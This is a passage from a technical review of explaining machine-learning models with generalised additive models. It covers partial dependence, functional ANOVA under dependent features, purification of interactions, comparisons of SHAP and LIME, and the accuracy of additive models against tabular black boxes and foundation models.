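X₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j, and the sum runs over N rows of data. To estimate the age curve at 60, for example, one sets every patient's age to 60, leaves the rest of each record unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. This requires only the model's outputs, but it requires many of them. Selbæk and Hammer use 25 values of each feature and 300 rows, so each curve takes 7,500 predictions.

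For the product, PD₁(x₁) is x₁ times the average of x₂. Subtracting the curve's average gives the main effect of x₁ from the functional ANOVA. More generally, if the features are independent, adding the centred partial dependence curves to the average prediction gives the best additive approximation of the model in mean square. Selbæk and Hammer present this as a known result and prove it from Hoeffding's decomposition, but it also has a short direct proof. Let cⱼ be the centred curve for feature j, let g = E[f] + Σ cⱼ(xⱼ) be the additive approximation, and let r = f − g be the error.

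1. Because the features are independent, learning the value of xⱼ gives no information about the others. PDⱼ(xⱼ) therefore equals E[f | xⱼ], the average prediction among cases that actually have that value.
2. At a given value of xⱼ, the other centred curves still average zero, so g averages E[f] + cⱼ(xⱼ), which is PDⱼ(xⱼ). By step 1, f has the same average. The error r therefore averages zero at every value of every feature.
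3. It follows that r is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, and so with every additive function.
4. Let h be any other additive function. Then f − h = r + (g − h), and g − h is additive, so it is uncorrelated with r. Hence E[(f − h)²] = E[r²] + E[(g − h)²], which is smallest when h = g.

The additive share is 1 − E[r²] / Var(f), and everything that g misses is interaction. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that explaining a black box with one curve per feature loses the same information as fitting an additive model from the start, although the black box can still use its interactions to predict. They also note that when features are independent, stretching or shrinking the curves can't improve the fit. An improvement on new data therefore suggests that the features are dependent.

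### When the features also depend on each other

Step 1 fails if the features are dependent. Patients with a high x₁ may then have unusual values of x₂, but partial dependence still averages over all patients' x₂. Step 2 also fails, because the other curves no longer average to zero at a given value of xⱼ.

Dependence between features does not distort partial dependence curves if the model is a GAM. The curve for xⱼ is then fⱼ(xⱼ) plus a constant, so centring it recovers the model's own curve exactly. As Friedman explains, distortion arises only when features both interact and are associated with each other. The average can then give a lot of weight to combinations that hardly ever occur. In the thermometer example, a partial dependence curve would include the model's predictions for patients who read 41 °C on one thermometer and 36 °C on the other.

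The product shows how large the failure can be. Let x₁ and x₂ be normally distributed with average 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Both partial dependence curves are flat, because each has a slope of zero, so their sum reproduces none of the variance. But when x₁ is far from zero, x₂ is probably on the same side of zero, and the product tends to be large and positive. The best additive fit uses this:

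0.5 + 0.4(x₁² − 1) + 0.4(x₂² − 1)

It reproduces 64 per cent of the variance. A share calculated from partial dependence curves can therefore be far too low, and Selbæk and Hammer even observed negative shares on dependent data. Their check for dependence would miss the problem here, because stretching a flat curve does not improve it.

In 2007 Hooker proposed a generalised functional ANOVA for dependent features. It chooses all the terms together to minimise

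∫ (Σ f_S(x_S) − f(x))² p(x) dx

where S runs over all sets of features, including the empty set, and p is the density of the data. In place of the earlier averaging condition, it requires that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller selection of its own features. This condition, hierarchical orthogonality, means that f₁₂ can't contain anything that a function of x₁ alone or x₂ alone could explain. For the correlated product, it gives x₁ the main effect 0.4(x₁² − 1) and leaves to the interaction only what the best additive fit misses.

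Under the weaker condition, some terms may be correlated with each other, so the variances of the terms no longer add up to the variance of the output. With three features, for example, the main effect of x₁ is uncorrelated with the terms for (x₁, x₂), (x₁, x₃) and all three features, but it may be correlated with the main effect of x₂ (*A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, 2014).

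With three or more dependent features, the main effects may not add up to the best additive fit. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be −1 or +1, and let the model be x₁x₂. Add a third feature, x₃, that the model ignores but that equals x₁x₂ in 95 per cent of cases. The generalised ANOVA gives one pair term and no main effects, which describes the model correctly. But the best additive fit is 0.9x₃, which explains 81 per cent of the variance. A surrogate GAM could therefore approximate a black box well by relying entirely on a feature that the black box never uses.

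Hooker's decomposition also needs data that cover the feature space. If x₁ and x₂ were always equal, their product would be x₁², and we could not tell from the data whether this was a main effect of x₁, a main effect of x₂ or an interaction. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) gives conditions on the joint distribution that guarantee a unique decomposition. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the features lie in a box and that, inside the box, their joint density is bounded and never falls below some positive number. The two thermometers' readings violate this condition because they never lie far apart.

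Under their assumption, Ferrere and colleagues found the first explicit building blocks for the terms when features are continuous and dependent. For each set of features, they multiply one polynomial per feature, each averaging zero between −1 and 1, and divide the product by the features' joint density. Averaging over the data multiplies by that density and cancels the division, so the building blocks satisfy hierarchical orthogonality even when the features are dependent. An analyst then only has to estimate each building block's weight by least squares from the black box's outputs.

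*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proposes a different condition for those who don't want main effects to reflect the correlations in the data. Under this condition, a feature's main effect is always its partial dependence curve minus a constant. The resulting decomposition is also unique, and a common version of SHAP follows from it by splitting each interaction equally among its features. For the correlated product, this decomposition gives x₁ a flat main effect, while Hooker's gives it a U-shaped one.

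Both curves are correct. The flat curve shows what happens to the average prediction if somebody changes x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. The U-shaped curve is part of the additive function that best matches the predictions for cases like those in the data.

### How main effects and interactions trade places

Models that contain both main effects and pair terms raise a more practical problem, because amounts can move between the terms without changing any prediction. For every number α,

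x₁x₂ = −α² + αx₁ + αx₂ + (x₁ − α)(x₂ − α)

Four choices of α give four descriptions of the drug and the gene.

| α | Constant | Effect of the drug alone | Pair term, drug and gene | Pair term, only one | Pair term, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0.9 | −0.81 | +0.9 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.81 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

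All four rows give the same predictions, but a reader of the first row would think that the drug does nothing by itself, while a reader of the last would think that it always adds a full point, with an odd correction for patients who have neither the drug nor the gene. The functional ANOVA gives the row with α = 0.5 if 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the row with α = 0.9 if both features equal 1 in 90 per cent of cases.

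Centring every term doesn't solve this problem, although it is enough to determine the curves of a plain GAM uniquely unless its features are redundant. If both features are equally likely to be −1 or +1, one can write x₁x₂ as 5x₁ + x₁(x₂ − 5). Both parts average zero over the data, but the first gives x₁ a large main effect that the functional ANOVA doesn't. This happens because the pair term averages −5, rather than zero, when x₁ = 1.

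Lengerich and colleagues turned the stricter condition into a procedure called purification. It works on any model whose output is constant within bins of the features, such as a tree ensemble, because each pair term is then a table with a row for each bin of one feature and a column for each bin of the other.

1. Compute the average of each row, weighting each cell by how common it is. Subtract that average from the row and add it to the first feature's main effect.
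2. Do the same with the columns and the second feature's main effect.
3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Move the average of each main effect into the constant.

If the model has terms that involve three or more features, the procedure starts with the terms that involve the most features and works down. In the first row of the table above, with equal weights, the cells for patients on the drug average 0.5, so the procedure moves that amount to the drug's main effect. The remaining values average −0.25 without the gene and +0.25 with it, and these amounts move to the gene's main effect. The pair term is now +0.25 where the two features agree and −0.25 where they differ, as in the second row. The OR function, which is 1 if either feature is 1, has the same pair term after this procedure, but with the signs reversed. One pass is enough with equal weights, and in tests with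 random weights a few passes moved almost everything.

The weights matter because they represent the distribution of the data. Lengerich and colleagues regard the true distribution as the right choice, but it is rarely known. They tried equal weights, the frequencies in the training data, and a mixture of the two. When they trained models to imitate the commercial risk score in COMPAS, a reoffending dataset from Florida, the strength of the purified main effects varied considerably with the weights.

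Purification can also change conclusions about what a learning method can do. Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) simulated several kinds of genetic interaction, and their results seemed to show that random forests are poor at learning them. Their "interaction only" simulation had no main effects as written. Lengerich and colleagues found that after purification it has a main effect of 0.5 for each of the two genetic variants, compared with 1.5 in the "synergistic" simulation, while the interactions are equally strong. They suggest a more optimistic reading, that forests find an interaction more easily when its features also have strong main effects.

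On the California housing data, a boosted-tree model's pair term for latitude and longitude assigned the highest property values to locations in the Pacific Ocean. These values came from the separate influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas, and purification removed them from the pair term.

Lengerich and colleagues also trained models on MIMIC-III, a set of intensive-care records, to predict whether patients would die during their stay. They fitted one of these models, a GAM with pair terms, in two stages, first the main effects and then the pair terms on the remaining error. This should leave little for purification to move, and the age curve hardly changed. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that reflects kidney function, changed substantially. Urea nitrogen takes part in many interactions, and the pair terms had evidently absorbed some of its main effect.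 Its purified curve also had different shapes near a level of 50 depending on the weights used in purification, so a doctor could draw different conclusions about the risk at that level from the same model.

Some of the purified curves were also more jagged than the originals. Since purification doesn't change the model's predictions, the jaggedness must already have been in the pair terms, where it was harder to see. Lengerich and colleagues take this as a sign that tree-based models estimate interactions noisily, and they suggest that smoothing the pair terms could make the models more accurate and easier to read.

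## Do attribution methods recover an additive model's contributions?

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the attribution method SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), point out that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A GAM is therefore a convenient test case, because a method's attributions can be checked against the model's own contributions. SHAP recovers these contributions almost perfectly, while LIME, another popular method, mostly does not, though part of the gap comes from differing definitions of a contribution.

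### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP borrows from the theory of cooperative games, in which players earn a sum together and have to divide it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the sum is the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. The division depends on a value function v(S), which is the output we would expect if we knew only the values of the features in the set S. This is the prediction when S contains every feature and the average prediction when S is empty.

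Suppose that one learns the features one at a time. Each new feature raises or lowers the expected output by some amount, which can depend on the order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that amount over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and S runs over all sets of features that leave out feature i. The first bracket is the proportion of feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features there are six orders, and a given feature comes first in two of them, so the empty set has weight 2/6.

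*An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models* (Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti, 2024) lists four conditions, and only this formula satisfies all four. The contributions add up to the total. Two features that always add the same amount get the same contribution. A feature that never adds anything gets zero. If one game is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution in that game is the sum of its contributions in the other two.

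In the worked example in log-odds, age raised the probability of disease by between 0.098 and 0.142, depending on the order in which the features were added. With a patient whose three curves are all at zero as the baseline, SHAP averages over the six orders and gives +0.120 to age, +0.060 to blood pressure and −0.030 to weight, which add up to the full rise of 0.150. On the log-odds scale, every order gives the same numbers, +0.8, +0.4 and −0.2, so the average equals the GAM's own contributions. A fair test therefore has to apply the attribution method on the scale on which the model is additive. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) does so when it compares SHAP and LIME with the known contributions in logistic regression and naive Bayes, two classifiers whose log-odds are a sum of one term per feature.

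The formula takes a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each extra feature. Kernel SHAP, a popular implementation, estimates the result from a sample of subsets.

### Two ways to leave a feature out

There are two common choices of value function, and they treat the unknown features differently. Observational SHAP averages the model's output over cases that share the known values:

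v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Interventional SHAP sets the known features to their values and draws the others from the data regardless, as partial dependence does:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X₋S)]

Interventional Shapley values recover the centred contributions of a GAM. Revealing the value of feature i replaces the average of its curve, E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)], with the curve's value at xᵢ and leaves every other term unchanged. The expected output therefore changes by the centred contribution, fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)], whatever order the features are revealed in. The argument doesn't assume that the features are independent. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove this result as part of a more general theorem in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*.

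The observational version does need independence. Bordt and von Luxburg show this with the model x₁ + x₂, where the two features are normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1. Take a correlation of 0.5, as in the earlier backfitting example. Learning x₁ then also suggests a value of 0.5x₁ for the other feature, so v({1}) = 1.5x₁, and similarly v({2}) = 1.5x₂. Averaging over the two orders gives

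φ₁ = 1.25x₁ − 0.25x₂

For a case with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 2, observational SHAP gives x₁ a contribution of −0.5, although x₁ adds nothing to the output. Interventional SHAP gives 0 to x₁ and 2 to x₂.

The two thermometers are an extreme case, because a reading of 39 °C on either one implies about 39 °C on the other. Either reading alone is therefore enough to predict a score of about +2 from model B. As a result, observational SHAP gives each thermometer about +1, while interventional SHAP gives +2 to the first and 0 to the second, matching their contributions in the model.

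Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the standard Kernel SHAP software. They trained a GAM on a travel dataset from US census records and computed SHAP values for one feature across the test cases. The values lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve for that feature, although the curve was a step function. Such a curve would be hard to recover with any method that relies on slopes, because it is flat everywhere except at its jumps.

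A related result holds for the importance of a feature across a whole dataset. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti divide the variance of a GAM's total score among its features, and define the value of a set of features as the variance of the sum of their terms. Each feature's Shapley value is then the covariance between its term and the total, even when the features are dependent. In model C, where the thermometers have slopes of 2 and −1, the first gets about 200 per cent of the variance and the second about −100 per cent. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti consider SHAP less suitable for GAMs because, in their view, it assumes a linear model and independent features. Lundberg and Lee's closed formula for linear models does make those assumptions, but Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem shows that interventional SHAP needs neither.

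### What SHAP does with an interaction

Black boxes usually have interactions, and SHAP has to put them somewhere. Bordt and von Luxburg show exactly where they go. They require two things of a value function: v(S) must equal the prediction when S contains every feature, and it must not depend on the values of features outside S. Every such value function corresponds to exactly one way of splitting the model into a constant, main effects and interactions. The term for a set S is

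f_S(x_S) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S| − |L|} v(L)

For two features, the pair term is v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Conversely, v(S) is the sum of all the terms whose features lie inside S. So anyone who chooses a value function also chooses a decomposition, perhaps without noticing. The interventional value function gives the decomposition of Hiabu and colleagues, which is the same as the functional ANOVA when the features are independent.

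SHAP then divides each interaction equally among its features:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

The drug-and-gene model x₁x₂ shows the effect, with 0 and 1 again equally likely for both features. For a patient on the drug, SHAP gives the drug its main effect of +1/4 plus half the pair term. That half is +1/8 if the patient has the gene and −1/8 if not.

| Patient | Output | SHAP, drug | SHAP, gene | Best additive fit, drug | Best additive fit, gene |
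|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and gene | 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Drug only | 0 | 1/8 | −3/8 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Gene only | 0 | −3/8 | 1/8 | −1/4 | 1/4 |
| Neither | 0 | −1/8 | −1/8 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

For a patient on the drug, the additive fit gives the drug a contribution of +1/4 whether or not the patient has the gene, while SHAP gives it 3/8 with the gene and 1/8 without. The SHAP values plus the average output of 1/4 always equal the model's output, whereas the additive fit never does. When plotted against the drug, the drug's SHAP values scatter around the additive curve, and their average for patients on the drug is exactly 1/4.

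The equal split also loses information. A GAM that adds 3/8 for each feature would give a patient the same two contributions, so a reader can't tell from them that the drug does nothing without the gene. A feature's main effect and its share of an interaction can also cancel out. Hiabu and colleagues take the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, with standardised features that have a correlation of 0.3. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of x₁ is +0.4 and its half of the interaction is −0.4, so its SHAP value is 0 even though x₁ affects the prediction.

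One remedy is to report the interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1 they are ordinary SHAP values, and with n equal to the number of features they are the complete decomposition. The n-Shapley values recover any additive model whose interactions involve at most n features, under the same conditions as before.

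### How much interaction ordinary classifiers contain

Bordt and von Luxburg also used the complete decomposition to measure how far a model is from a GAM. They calculated the average number of features per term, giving more weight to terms that are larger on average. They did this for GAMs, boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers (which classify a case by looking up the most similar training cases), on four datasets with few enough features to estimate every term.

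The amount of interaction varied widely. On the more complex datasets, some model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. But the nearest-neighbour classifiers had very high interaction and tended to be less accurate than the GAMs, so a model can contain far more interaction than its accuracy requires. Interaction is also an imperfect guide to how hard a model is to explain, since anyone can understand a nearest-neighbour prediction by looking at the cases it is based on.

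High-order terms are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a function that alternates between 0 and 1 like the squares of a k-dimensional chessboard. Apart from a constant, its decomposition has a single term, which involves all k features. They estimated the value function with between 100 and 1,000,000 samples. For k = 3, the estimates became precise with enough samples. For k = 7, they could reliably detect a high-order term but could not estimate its size precisely, because the formula for f_S makes a seven-feature term a signed sum of 128 averages, each with its own sampling error. With too few samples, the errors also appeared as lower-order interactions that the function doesn't have.

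Main effects are much easier to estimate than high-order terms. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on the travel data, 500 samples per average were enough to estimate the main effects precisely, while many of the smaller high-order terms were still imprecise with 5,000. A GAM has only main effects, so a test on GAMs avoids the estimation of high-order terms, which is the part most likely to go wrong on a black box.

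### LIME's coefficients are slopes

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the black box's outputs near the case being explained. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes LIME as a locally weighted linear model around one observation. The version for numerical features works as follows.

1. Generate several thousand artificial cases by randomly changing the features of the original case.
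2. Ask the black box for its output on each of them.
3. Give more weight to the artificial cases that are closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear regression to the weighted outputs and report its coefficients.

Each LIME coefficient estimates how steeply the output changes with one feature near this case. Günther, Szabados and colleagues therefore group LIME with gradient-based methods in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025). But a feature's slope is different from its contribution. For the term x₂² in the simulated model of Lou and colleagues, the contribution at x₂ = 1.5 is 2.25 minus an average, while the slope is 3. Multiplying the slope by the feature's value gives 4.5, which isn't the contribution either.

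At the bottom of a U-shaped curve, the slope is zero, so LIME would assign the feature no effect, even though its contribution in the GAM is at its most negative. Slopes and contributions agree only for straight lines, where the centred contribution equals the slope times the feature's distance from its average. According to Günther and colleagues, earlier theory shows that SHAP recovers GAMs, but the corresponding result for LIME covers only linear functions.

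Some versions of LIME come closer to recovering an additive model's contributions. Lundberg and Lee's definition, which covers both SHAP and LIME, uses a linear function of yes-or-no variables that indicate whether each feature is present. Each coefficient is then the difference in the function's output between having the feature and not having it. *Can I trust you more?* (2018) replaces the local linear model with a local GAM, which can include interactions. A feature's attribution is then the value of its fitted curve at the case in question.

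### A test on 2,000 additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, ran the most extensive of these comparisons. They generated 2,000 random formulas with 2 to 1,024 features, using operations such as squares, logarithms, products and ratios. Some formulas contained interactions of two or three features, and some left most features unused. They also trained spline GAMs and additive neural networks on three real datasets: Boston house prices, the COMPAS reoffending data, and home-equity credit applications from the credit-scoring company FICO. Finally, they trained a convolutional network with an additive structure on small images of handwritten digits.

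The five methods tested were Kernel SHAP, LIME, partial dependence, SHAPR and MAPLE. SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on each other, so it is close to observational SHAP. MAPLE fits a local linear model, as LIME does, but uses a forest of decision trees to decide which cases count as nearby.

Many of the models had some interaction terms, and none of the five methods reports interactions. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore linked each term in the model to every term in the explanation that shares a feature with it, and compared totals within each linked group. For example, if a model had a joint term for age and blood pressure and a separate term for weight, they would compare the joint term with the sum of the explanation's contributions for age and blood pressure, and the weight term with the explanation's contribution for weight.

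Their main measure of error is the cosine distance between the list of true contributions and the list given by the explanation. It is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It ignores overall size, so an explanation that doubled every contribution would still score 0.

| Model | SHAP | SHAPR | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
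| Boston, GAM | 0.001 | 0.111 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston, network | 0.001 | 0.209 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.000 | – | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS, network | 0.001 | – | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO, GAM | 0.003 | – | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| FICO, network | 0.001 | – | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| Digits, network | 0.049 | 0.175 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's error on the GAMs was at most 0.003, while LIME's ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. LIME's error was much lower on the networks trained on the same data, between 0.06 and 0.19. A plausible reason is that ordinary neural networks learn fairly smooth curves, as Agarwal and colleagues found, whereas the GAMs' splines had 25 basis functions per curve. LIME estimates contributions using a slope, which is more accurate when the curve is closer to a straight line.

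Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR did worse than plain SHAP, since SHAPR was designed to handle dependent features better. Bordt and von Luxburg's theorem predicts this result on the Boston data, because observational SHAP doesn't recover a GAM when features are correlated, as they are there. The theorem can't explain the result on the random formulas, whose features were independent. SHAP and SHAPR should agree on those formulas, but SHAPR still did much worse on interactions, which suggests errors in its estimates.

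On the random formulas, every method's error grew with the number of features and with the number and order of the interactions. But the comparison is uneven because the methods often failed to return any explanation. SHAP explained 91 per cent of the formulas, partial dependence 82, MAPLE 80, SHAPR 40 and LIME 39. LIME seemed to improve as the number of features grew only because it failed on the harder formulas.

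Exact interventional SHAP can't fail this test on any model, so SHAP's success is less informative than it looks. By Shapley's fourth condition, a feature's SHAP value for a sum is the sum of its SHAP values for the terms. A feature that doesn't appear in a term gets nothing from it, so the features that do appear share the term's value minus its average. Adding these shares over a linked group gives the group's true total minus its average, however complicated the interactions inside it. SHAP's errors here must therefore come from approximation. The software sampled subsets of features and used a summary of 100 points in place of the full dataset, and both approximations matter more when a formula has many features and strong interactions.

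For the same reason, the test does not measure whether SHAP divides interactions sensibly. If the model is x₁x₂, the drug and the gene form one group, and an explanation that gave everything to the gene would score as well as an equal split. Carmichael and Scheirer recognise a version of this problem, in which a method that assigned the whole output to one large interaction would get a perfect error score. They therefore add a second score for how closely the groups of features in the explanation match those in the model. This score was 0.98 for SHAP on the Boston data but 0.5 for every method on the digits.

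### Why partial dependence scored so badly

Partial dependence gives the odd result in the table. Its centred curves match a GAM's exactly, so its error should be close to zero, but its error on the GAMs ranges from 0.34 to 0.82.

The most likely cause is that the partial dependence values were not centred. Carmichael and Scheirer calculated partial dependence at 100 points for each feature, interpolated between them, and used the resulting values as contributions. Each uncentred value includes the constant, so an explanation built from them counts the constant once for every feature.

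In the worked example, the patient's true contributions are +0.8, +0.4 and −0.2 and the average log-odds are −2.0, so the raw partial dependence values are −1.2, −1.6 and −2.2. Their cosine distance from the true contributions is 1.43, which means the two vectors are more than a right angle apart, even though all three curves have exactly the right shape. Adding 2.0 to each value reduces the distance to zero.

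Carmichael and Scheirer did adjust for such conventions for SHAP. Because SHAP values are centred, they added back the average of each true contribution, which they took from the model that SHAP was supposed to explain. For LIME, they undid the standardisation of the features. They derived no corresponding correction for partial dependence. Their plots also fit this account, since some of the explained curves follow the true curve but sit above or below it throughout. They rightly point out that an offset matters in practice, because explanation software often ranks features by the size of their contributions.

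Two other explanations are weaker. The first is a mismatch of scale. The GAMs for COMPAS and FICO add in log-odds, so averaging probabilities instead would distort the curves. Software differs in which scale it uses, and the documentation for one tool, SelfExplainML's *PDP (Partial Dependence Plot)*, specifies log-odds for yes-or-no outcomes. But the Boston model predicts a price, which involves no such conversion, and partial dependence still scored 0.34 there. The second explanation, interactions, can't account for much either, since nearly all the terms in the Boston and COMPAS models matched single features. Repeating the test with centred curves would show whether centring explains the results. Until then, the figures for partial dependence are poor evidence that it misdescribes additive models.

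LIME and MAPLE may have lost points in a similar way. A slope times a standardised feature is zero when the feature is at its mean, but the model's own term may not be zero there. This is in addition to the problem that a slope is not itself a contribution.

### What a pass or a failure implies

In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, an earlier version of the study, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) concede that the test can expose a bad method but can't prove that a method is faithful for all models. They argue that a method that does badly on additive models shouldn't be expected to do well on black boxes, because ordinary neural networks have more interactions than the models in the test. They conclude that developers shouldn't show such a method's explanations to users.

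This argument works if the method is wrong about the model. MAPLE, for instance, missed the effect of one Boston feature altogether, which a difference in centring can't explain. The argument is weaker if the method measures something else. The test defines a contribution as the value of a term in a sum, and SHAP uses the same definition apart from centring. LIME estimates how the output responds to small changes in the input, which can be just what a user wants to know. LIME's coefficients can therefore be useful, but one shouldn't read them as contributions.

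Passing this test mainly shows that the software estimates SHAP values correctly. Günther and colleagues call the recovery results reassuring sanity checks, but say that they don't cover the complex models for which people most need explanations. SHAP values for a black box depend on the order of the features and on how interactions are divided, neither of which affects the values for a GAM. There is also no list of true contributions to compare a black box's SHAP values with.

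A shortcut for judging explanations of a black-box model is to check whether the contributions add up to the prediction. Carmichael and Scheirer compared this measure with the true quality of the explanations. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two was 1.0 for the COMPAS network but only 0.2 for the FICO GAM, so contributions can add up to the prediction and still be individually wrong.

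### Questions that a contribution cannot answer

Suppose SHAP correctly gives a 60-year-old patient an age contribution of +0.8. A reader can't tell from that number whether the patient's risk would go up or down at 61, because the age curve could be rising, falling or flat at 60.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formalises this observation as a theorem. The theorem applies to any method that meets two conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if the model is additive, each feature's contribution must depend only on that feature's term. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

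In the theorem, a user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near a given case, for example that the output rises with a feature or that it falls. The user may apply any rule, but sees only the attribution for that case. Let the specificity be the probability that the rule correctly accepts the first description when it is true, and the sensitivity the probability that it correctly chooses the second, in both cases for the least favourable model. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, then

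specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin does equally well. The class is rich enough if it includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces, which neural networks of moderate size can represent.

The proof uses the fact that a contribution depends on the function's average. However the model behaves near the case, one can raise or lower the function far away until the average produces the desired contribution. Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate this with models that have a single feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the point 0.1, models that are identical from −0.1 to 0.3 can have a SHAP value of 0 or of 1, and models with the same SHAP value can behave quite differently in that range. With only one feature there are no interactions, so these models are GAMs and SHAP recovers their contributions exactly. The limitation therefore applies to contributions themselves, including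 those read directly from a GAM.

The worst-case model may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For random one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x, under a suitable distribution of the data, the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and asked whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They found the correct answers by changing each feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and recording the network's output.

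SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. On tabular data, LIME thus ranks above SHAP, the reverse of their order on GAMs, as one would expect if SHAP estimates contributions and LIME estimates slopes.

The theorem is about a single attribution, so it does not rule out learning an additive model's behaviour from many attributions. If a researcher plots many patients' SHAP values for age against their ages, the points trace the GAM's age curve and show whether risk rises at 60. In a model with interactions, the points scatter because each includes a share of terms that depend on the patient's other features, and the direction for one patient may differ from the overall trend.

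Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring how much an explanation narrows down the possible models. They start with all functions of a given kind that make the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also produce the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random noise. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about trees known to be shallow. A shallow tree can combine only a few features in any prediction, so this condition limits interactions much as an additive model does. Alternatively, the developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the case and not just at one point.

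For questions about small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the features and querying the model again. For ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to find out whether a 5 per cent change in the features can move the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. In a GAM the features act separately, so one can read the effect of any such change from the curves without querying the model.

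## Can an additive model replace or imitate a black box?

A rival GAM can replace a black box if it predicts about as well. If people have to keep the black box, a surrogate GAM can imitate it.

### How far GAMs lag behind in accuracy

GAMs now compete with more accurate models than they did a few years ago. For a long time, the most accurate models for tabular data (rows of cases, with one column per feature) were mostly boosted trees, such as those built by XGBoost, but tabular foundation models have since overtaken them. A developer trains such a model once, on a very large number of datasets, usually artificial ones. A user then gives it the labelled cases of a new dataset and the cases to predict, and it does so without further training.

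TabArena, a public benchmark, compares models on 51 datasets and converts the results into Elo ratings. An untuned random forest has a fixed rating of 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it about ten times for every loss. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, tuned neural networks and boosted trees ranked highest. The order had changed by the end of October 2026, when *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) published the ratings of 99 entries.

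| Model | Type | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, best version | Additive | 988 | 435 |
| Random forest, untuned | Black box | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| XGBoost, untuned | Black box | 1,209 | 1,212 |
| Explainable boosting machine, best version | GAM | 1,254 | 1,150 |
| XGBoost, tuned | Black box | 1,336 | 1,422 |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 1,807 |
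| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 2,395 |

By these ratings, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) should beat tuned XGBoost on about 38 per cent of datasets, TabPFN-3 on about 10 per cent and Kumo-Tabular on fewer than 2 per cent. Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, but the leaderboard also compares each model's error with the lowest error on each dataset. On average, the lowest error is 21 per cent below the EBM's, 18 per cent below tuned XGBoost's and 12 per cent below TabPFN-3's.

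Most of the EBM's shortfall against XGBoost comes from regression, where the outcome is a quantity. On the 13 regression datasets, the EBM's average rank is 65.2 out of 99, against 42.8 for tuned XGBoost. On the 38 classification datasets, the averages are about 51.5 and 47.5.

A GAM with only one curve per feature would probably rate even lower, because the EBM software adds terms for pairs of features by default. *BAM* reports a typical error of 99.8 for an EBM without pair terms when predicting hourly bicycle rentals, compared with 49.4 for an EBM with them. On income and diabetes datasets, though, the EBM without pair terms roughly matched the black boxes.

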